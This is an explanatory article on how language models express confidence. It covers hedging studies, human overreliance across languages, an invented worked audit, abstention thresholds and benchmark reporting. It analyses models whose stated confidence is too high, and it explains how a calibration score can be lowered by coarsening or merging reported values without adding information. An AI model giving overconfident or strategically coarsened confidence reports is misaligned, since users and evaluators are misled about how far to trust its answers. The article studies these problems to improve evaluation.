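The main measure is 1 minus the average gap between the number assigned to the model's phrase and the model's internal confidence, with each tenth of the confidence range weighted equally. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. Before training, the three models scored 0.52 or 0.53 by default and between 0.55 and 0.59 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty. After training with phrases worked naturally into the sentence, they scored 0.71, 0.78 and 0.79. The largest model also improved on two sets of questions it had not trained on, though its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across those two sets and the one it had trained on.

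A score of 0.78 still means an average gap of 22 points. The width of the categories can explain only a small part of this gap, since none in the table is more than 15 points wide. A version of the model that predicted a number instead of writing a phrase scored 0.81, only slightly better.

The trained models can sound odd. The largest one used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its answers to one set of questions. It might name a film's director and add that this person almost certainly did not direct the film. The phrase matches the table, but most people with so little confidence would say they were guessing or didn't know. Eikema and colleagues also point out that the method can't stop a model from being confidently wrong, because it uses no information about which answers are correct.

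Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in a similar way, using sentences that larger models wrote at five levels of confidence. Its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28 on one set of questions. On SimpleQA, where it had been far too confident, the ECE fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

Yeh and colleagues edit a model's answers without changing the model. They estimate how sure an answer should sound, correct the estimate using past outcomes, look up phrases that readers would interpret as expressing that level of confidence, and have another model rewrite the answer with them. Because the method uses outcomes, it can correct confident mistakes. When the starting estimate was agreement among samples, the method reduced the distribution version of the ECE by 45% to 59% on three datasets.

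The readers in this experiment were three small language models, which also supplied the meanings of the phrases. Small models from the same three families did worse in the round-trip test than always answering 50. Yeh and colleagues checked their simulated readers against the human ratings from Tao and colleagues, but an experiment with human readers could easily show a smaller improvement.

### How readers respond

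Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how a model's phrasing affects whether people rely on it. They recruited 135 people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Participants saw difficult geography questions with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. Each person did this in both languages.

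The researchers combined these choices with the results of a separate test of models on exam questions. The table shows how often people relied on strongly worded replies, how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, and the product of these two rates, which estimates how often a strongly worded answer would be both wrong and relied on.

| Language | People rely | GPT-4o is wrong | Both |
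|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o used weak expressions of certainty in 59% of its Japanese answers and only about 4% of its English ones. This extra hedging may not protect Japanese readers, because they were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so readers may attach less meaning to them.

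Rathi and colleagues call this overreliance, which seems too harsh for GPT-4o in English. Its strongly worded answers were right 89% of the time, so relying on them is sensible if looking things up takes any effort. The term fits Llama-3.1-8B better, because 70% of its strongly worded Japanese answers were wrong. These models are from 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but the readers' habits may well have lasted longer.

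The experiment recorded people's choices but not the probabilities they took the hedges to express, so it can't show why someone relied on a hedged reply in Japanese. That person may have taken the hedge to mean 80% instead of 60%, or may have taken it to mean 60% in both languages and been less inclined to look things up.

### Separating three faults

A reader can end up with the wrong probability because the model's internal estimate was poor, because the model chose a poor word for it, or because the reader took the word in an unusual way. The reader's total error is the sum of the three:

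reader's number − accuracy = (internal estimate − accuracy) + (word's usual meaning − internal estimate) + (reader's number − word's usual meaning)

Suppose a model is right on 60% of some type of question, but its internal estimate is 85%. It writes "likely", which people usually take to mean 70% but one reader takes to mean 60%. The three errors of +25, −15 and −10 points cancel, so the reader gets the right number by accident. If the developer trains the model to choose words that match its internal estimate, and this reader still interprets them as 10 points lower than usual, the reader will arrive at 75%, which is 15 points too high.

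Some measurements respond to only one of the faults, and others mix them.

| Measurement | Internal estimate | Choice of word | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among sampled answers, compared with accuracy | yes | no | no |
| Phrase chosen for a probability given in the prompt | no | yes | no |
| Usual meaning of the phrase, compared with agreement | no | yes | no |
| Readers' numbers, compared with the usual meaning | no | no | yes |
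| ECE of hedged answers, scored with a mapper | yes | yes | no |
| How often people rely on wrong answers | yes | yes | yes |

The second and third rows can give different results. GPT-5.4 chose suitable likelihood phrases when the prompt contained the probabilities, so it knows roughly what the words mean. Yet the GPT-5 models that Liu and Cohan tested barely distinguished between phrases when hedging their own answers. These models may know the vocabulary but fail to connect it to their internal confidence, which would also explain why training on their own samples helped the models in Eikema and colleagues' study. (Nobody has run all these tests on the same model, so this is only a plausible reading.)

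A model may repeat the same mistake in every sample but write "possibly" because of some other internal sign of doubt. The word is then a good choice, but the third row counts it as a fault.

Readers are the least studied of the three. In a simple experiment, the model would turn 30% into a phrase and a person would turn the phrase back into a number. Comparing the person's number with the one the model gives for the same phrase would show how far their interpretations differ. With bilingual participants, the experiment could also show whether a hedge means a higher probability in Japanese or whether people are just less inclined to look up the answer.

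## An audit of a model's confidence reports, worked through

When a model states its confidence as a number, an auditor doesn't have to translate a phrase into a probability and needs only the number and whether the answer was right. The audit below is invented, but it has the usual features of such reports. The model uses few values, most of them high, and is overconfident at every one.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
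|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 930 | 93% | 7 points |
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 90% | 300 | 264 | 88% | 2 points |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 points |
| All | 2,000 | 1,794 | 89.7% | 5.8 points |

With one group for each distinct value, the ECE is

0.5 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.058

All four gaps have the same sign, so they can't cancel. Any choice of bins therefore gives the same result, which is the average confidence, 95.5%, minus the accuracy.

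The Brier score is 0.09115. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 89.7% would score 0.09239, which is barely worse, and on these data its calibration error would be zero. The difference of 0.00124 is slightly smaller than its standard error, about 0.0013. So 2,000 answers are not enough to show that the model's reports beat a constant. (The constant has a small advantage, because nobody would have known the 89.7% beforehand.)

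The decomposition shows why the two scores are so close:

0.09115 = 0.00376 − 0.00500 + 0.09239

The calibration error of 0.00376 cancels three quarters of the resolution of 0.00500. Nearly nine tenths of that resolution comes from the 100 answers at 70%. The other three confidence values have true rates within five percentage points of each other, so they do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Replacing each value with its observed frequency would remove the calibration error and lower the Brier score to 0.08739.

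### Two kinds of "100%"

Suppose the developer also asked each question several times and counted how often the samples agreed. Of the 1,000 answers reported with 100% confidence, 700 had full agreement, and 7 of those (1%) were wrong. The other 300 had some disagreement, and 63 of those (21%) were wrong. Together, the two groups have the 7% error rate shown in the table.

Answers in the second group were right 79% of the time, less often than answers at 95% or 90%. Relabelling "100%" can't reveal this. Separating the two groups would improve the Brier score more than correcting all four labels would. It would raise the resolution from 0.0050 to 0.0092 and, with correct labels, lower the Brier score to 0.08319.

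For a user, the difference is larger than it appears from these scores. Suppose a mistake is as bad as having to do ten checks, and a check always finds any mistake. A user who knows only that "100%" answers are wrong 7% of the time should accept them all, for a loss equivalent to 70 × 10 = 700 checks. A user who can see the agreement would check the 300 doubtful answers and accept the rest, for a loss equivalent to 300 + 7 × 10 = 370 checks.

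Real models' confidence reports probably also omit distinctions of this kind. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities with its internal activity just before the answer. Each measure captured only part of the confidence information in that activity. However, agreement between samples will not always separate answers as cleanly as it does in the invented audit.

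An auditor who tries twenty signals and publishes the best split will exaggerate the difference in error rates. One safeguard is to choose the signal using half of the answers and measure the error rates on the other half.

### How many answers a check needs

Suppose the answers that a model gives at 95% are really right 90% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the model is calibrated, an auditor needs about

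n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

answers, where p₀ is the stated probability and p₁ the true one. For 95% and 90%, the two terms in the brackets are 0.427 and 0.252. Their sum squared is 0.461, and dividing by 0.05² gives 185.

| Stated | True | Answers needed | Answers in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 185 | 600 |
| 70% | 60% | about 170 | 100 |
| 90% | 88% | about 1,860 | 300 |
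| 99% | 98% | about 980 | none |

The model is clearly overconfident at 95%. At 90%, the two-point gap is only 1.2 standard errors, so the model may be calibrated there. At 70%, the ten-point gap is barely significant, and an audit with 100 answers at that level would detect a true gap of that size only about 58% of the time.

If "100%" means certainty, one error disproves it. An auditor can more usefully ask how many answers would show that the error rate is low. If the auditor finds no errors in 299 answers, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If there is even one error, the auditor needs more answers to show the same thing.

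These numbers assume independent answers. Asking 200 questions three times gives 600 answers, but a model that has a fact wrong will often repeat the mistake. The auditor should therefore treat the question as the unit of analysis, as Friedman and colleagues did with geopolitical forecasts. Grading errors also matter, especially near 100%. If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, a model that is always right will appear to have an error rate of 1%.

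### A top category of 90–100%

Many tests group all confidence levels from 90% up. Kumaran and colleagues asked models to pick one of ten confidence classes, each ten points wide, and the highest, "Almost certain", covered 90% to 100%. Ten equal-width evaluation bins have the same top category.

Suppose one model's answers in this category are right 99% of the time and another's are right 91% of the time. Both rates lie between 90% and 100%, so both models pass however much data is collected, even though the first makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers and the second makes 90.

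The difference barely affects the Brier score. If a model gives equal numbers of answers of both kinds, merging them raises the score by only 0.04² = 0.0016. In log-odds, though, 91% is about as far from 99% as it is from 50%. The gap also grows when a task has many parts. In one test from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, a model gets credit for a document only if it answers all 15 questions about it correctly. If errors are independent, a model with a 99% chance of getting each question right succeeds on 86% of documents, and one with a 91% chance succeeds on 24%.

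In the invented audit, 1,900 of the 2,000 answers have a stated confidence of 90% or more, and 91.3% of those 1,900 are right. If the developer had published their confidence only as "90–100%", the model would look calibrated. But the raw reports average 96.8%, so the model is overconfident by 5.5 points on these answers.

Splitting the top category needs little data. About 30 answers are enough to tell a rate of 91% from a claimed 99%, by the same formula as before. Smaller differences, such as 98% versus 99%, need many more answers.

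### Answering or abstaining as a two-value report

A model that may decline to answer reports its confidence on a two-value scale. Answering means its confidence is above some threshold, and abstaining means it is below.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) works out the confidence above which a model should answer rather than abstain. A right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores 0. With confidence c, the expected score from answering is c − λ(1 − c), which is positive when c is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% if λ is 1, 91% if λ is 10 and 99% if λ is 100. For anyone who loses more than nine times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, the threshold is above 90%, inside the top category that many tests don't divide.

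The table shows what would happen if the invented model abstained on more and more of its doubtful answers. The hallucination rate, a measure from Artificial Analysis, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The last two columns give the score per 100 questions.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
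|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 1,794 | 206 | 100% | 79.4 | −13.3 |
| All except those at 70% | 1,734 | 166 | 62% | 78.4 | 3.7 |
| Also not the 300 doubtful "100%" answers | 1,497 | 103 | 20% | 69.7 | 23.4 |
| Only the 700 with full agreement | 693 | 7 | 0.5% | 34.3 | 31.2 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but its hallucination rate falls from 100% to 0.5%. The best row for λ = 1 is the worst for λ = 10. A user who has the stated confidence and the agreement can choose any row, but one row's answers and abstentions are not enough to work out the others.

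### Abstention in autumn 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the hallucination rate along with a test of difficult factual questions. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, but gives no threshold. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to λ = 1.

The following figures are for version 1.1 of the test, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Some are calculated from the other published numbers, so they may be off by a point or more.

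| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Right ÷ (right + wrong) | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 87% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4% | 38% | 93% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% | 4% | 46 |

Across these four models, a decision to answer corresponds to a 79% to 96% chance of being right. A reader could easily think Fable's hallucination rate means that over half of its answers are wrong, when about one in eight is. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, which a reader could misread in the same way.

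Fable has the best net score, but a different penalty changes the order. If a mistake costs four times what a right answer gains, Fable scores 31 and both Gemini models about 40. If it costs ten times as much, Argon leads with about 27 and Fable falls to −41. (A developer who told Fable about the penalty might get more abstentions.)

A change in how often a model abstains can look like a change in its knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest rise in accuracy. The new model mostly declined questions that the old one would have got wrong. This is an improvement, but a user still can't tell an answer with a 60% chance of being right from one with a 99% chance.

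Dividing by the questions a model did not get right also means that a model that already knows most of the answers can lose points in the general index of Artificial Analysis (2026) by giving another right one, if the index simply adds the two parts. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of declining it. The gain in accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index. Its 12 wrong answers would be divided by 20 instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, which would subtract 0.14 points.

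### Whether models can set the threshold themselves

Wang and colleagues told ten models the penalty λ for a wrong answer and varied it from 0.1 to 100. The models barely changed how often they abstained. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they kept answering almost everything even when a mistake lost them 100 points. Wang and colleagues then made the decision for the models, abstaining whenever a model's stated confidence fell below λ/(1 + λ). This improved every model's score for penalties of 10 or more. But all ten averages stayed below zero, the score for never answering, because the stated confidence was much too high.

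Kumaran and colleagues got a more encouraging result on four-option factual questions. When the prompt stated no threshold, GPT-4o abstained about half the time at a calibrated confidence of 77%, and its abstention rate changed gradually above and below that level. When the prompt gave a threshold as a percentage, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, though Gemma 3 27B did so reliably only with a reworded prompt.

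A plausible explanation is that a model can compare its confidence with "80%" but does not work out that a penalty of 4 implies 80%. These models are all fairly old, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a developer who needs a particular threshold would be safer asking the model for a numerical confidence and applying the threshold in software.

### What benchmarks publish

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in developers' reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They propose reporting a calibration score with every benchmark result and adding a column for it to leaderboards. They also want evaluators to state whether each evaluation tests token probabilities, stated numbers or hedging. The proposal doesn't prescribe a report scale, evaluation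 bins or the release of raw reports, so two leaderboards could follow it and still publish calibration scores that can't be compared.

The tests that do measure confidence differ in all of these respects.

| Test | What the model reports | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence Bench | whole number from 0 to 100 | Brier score |
| Humanity's Last Exam, as run by Wang and colleagues | confidence, and whether to answer | ECE, Brier score and score under penalties |
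| AA-Omniscience | answer or abstain | right minus wrong |
| Artificial Analysis Decision Index | probability of each option | accuracy minus Brier score |

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. They chose the Brier score as the headline because it needs no bins. They also give an ECE with ten equal-width bins and, for some models, a smoothed version without bin edges. The ECE was 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a small difference, while the smoothed values were 0.059 and 0.115.

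With 200 questions, the ECE is very noisy. A perfectly calibrated model with a Brier score of 0.10 could average an ECE of nearly 0.06 with ten bins by chance. Much of Claude's ECE of 0.069, and of the 0.053 for a human volunteer who took the same test, may therefore be noise. The test is also barely long enough to check a single stated value, since the 185 answers needed to check "95%" would be nearly all of it.

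The Brier score has a different problem here, because its uncertainty term depends on the model's accuracy. In weather forecasting the term is the same for every forecaster, but in these tests the event being forecast is that the model's own answer is right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Claude was right 76.0% of the time, so reporting 76.0% for every answer would have scored 0.182. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so reporting 82.7% for every answer would have scored 0.143. Claude's actual reports improved on its constant report by 0.079, and Gemini's by 0.040. The two models therefore got the same score even though Gemini was more accurate and Claude's confidence reports were more informative.

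The problem is starker on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5-nano had the best Brier score of the ten models, 0.332, and Gemini 3 Flash had 0.485. If both were overconfident at every confidence level, each model's accuracy was its average confidence minus its ECE, or about 3% for GPT-5-nano and 39% for Gemini. GPT-5-nano came first mainly because it was less confident. A model that answered every question wrong with 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score.

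The Decision Index avoids this by subtracting the Brier score from accuracy. Artificial Analysis gives the score for one question as 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²), where p is the probability of the chosen answer and c is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. A right answer scores from 50 to 100 and a wrong one from 50 down to 0.

Artificial Analysis explains the formula as the payoff from answering only when p exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose that at threshold t, a right answer gains 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so the payoff is c − t. The model answers at every threshold below p, and adding up c − t from 0 to p gives cp − p²/2. Twice this is 2cp − p², which equals c − (p − c)² because c is 0 or 1. The formula therefore rewards reports that work for users with many different thresholds, which a two-value report cannot do. But the score depends mostly on accuracy. The invented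 model scores 90.3 with its original reports, 90.2 with a constant 89.7%, and 90.7 with corrected labels and the split by agreement.

### Lowering the error by coarsening reports

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can push its ECE toward zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. A developer can also improve ECE by less extreme methods. The table compares several ways of publishing the 2,000 invented answers.

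| Published confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four values | 0.058 | 0.00500 | 0.09115 |
| 95% for everything from 90% up, and 70% | 0.041 | 0.00464 | 0.08958 |
| 89.7% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.09239 |
| Each value replaced with its frequency | 0 | 0.00500 | 0.08739 |
| The same, with "100%" split by agreement | 0 | 0.00920 | 0.08319 |

In the second row, the developer merges three values into one, which improves both the ECE and the Brier score. Merging helps here for the same reason rounding helped overconfident forecasters. Correcting the labels without merging them lowers the Brier score further, as the fourth row shows.

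Errors with opposite signs can cancel when values are merged, as they do inside an evaluation bin. Suppose a model reports 85% and 95% confidence equally often and is right 82% and 98% of the time, respectively. Its ECE is 0.03. Replacing both values with 90% lowers the ECE to zero but raises the Brier score by 0.0055.

A leaderboard that listed only calibration would rank the three rows with an ECE of zero equally, although one of them is useless for choosing which answers to check. Adding the Brier score would help, but the constant scores only 0.00124 worse than the original reports, a difference too small to detect with 2,000 answers. Resolution separates the rows more clearly, and so does a count of how often the model used each value.

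Tests of consistency can also favour coarse reports. The Decision Index includes a test in which a model answers the same question in several forms and loses points if the probability it gives to the option it rates most likely changes. A model that always gave its top option the same probability would lose no points, as long as the top option stayed the same across the forms.

A developer who picks the version of a model with the lowest ECE may select for coarse reports without noticing.

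### What to record

To let others detect these problems, an auditor could keep a file with one line per answer, containing:

- an identifier for the question, so that repeated runs are not mistaken for new evidence
- the confidence exactly as the model reported it, before any rounding or relabelling
- whether the answer was right, wrong or partly right, and who or what graded it
- any refusal or abstention
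- at least one finer signal, such as agreement between samples or the token probabilities behind the number

The auditor should also publish the prompt and the model's settings. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and 11% at high effort. The prompt in Confidence Bench explains the numbers 25, 50 and 100 and uses 75 in its example, which may encourage models to choose those values. If the model reports its confidence in words, the auditor also needs to publish the table that converts them to numbers.

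An auditor needs to decide in advance how to score refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse hard questions look better than they are. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, so the rule could noticeably affect its score.

Confidence Bench keeps its questions private, to stop developers from training on them, and publishes aggregate results. It could also publish a file of identifiers, confidence values and marks without revealing the questions. Anyone could then try other bins, apply a bias-corrected estimator or compute the resolution.

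### Few values or many

A scale with fewer values is easier to check. If each value needs 185 answers and all values are equally common, a scale of four values needs 740 answers, one of the 21 multiples of five needs 3,885, and one of all 101 whole percentages needs 18,685. Real models use some values very rarely. If a value appears in 0.5% of answers, an auditor would have to collect about 37,000 answers to get 185 with that value. Hardly anyone can therefore test a developer's promise that all 101 values are calibrated.

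A fine scale keeps distinctions that users need and lets them choose their own thresholds. An auditor doesn't have to check every value separately. They can test 96%, 97% and 98% as one group and regroup them if the result looks suspicious, but they can't divide answers that the model has already put into one category.

There is therefore a stronger case for fine reports and coarse checks. The developer records the finest confidence the model can give, and the auditor chooses a few confidence groups before seeing the outcomes. These groups should be narrower near 100%, where a difference of a few percentage points can mean several times as many mistakes. For example, the auditor could use edges at 90%, 95% and 99%, which are the confidence levels above which an answer is worth acting on if a mistake does 9, 19 or 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

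A developer may still want to show users only the values that passed the check. This is reasonable if users would read "97%" as more exact than it is, and if the developer keeps the original number. In the invented audit, a useful scale for these users would have a separate label for the 700 answers with a 1% error rate. The 90% and 95% reports could share one label, because their true rates of 88% and 90% are too close to tell apart with this many answers.
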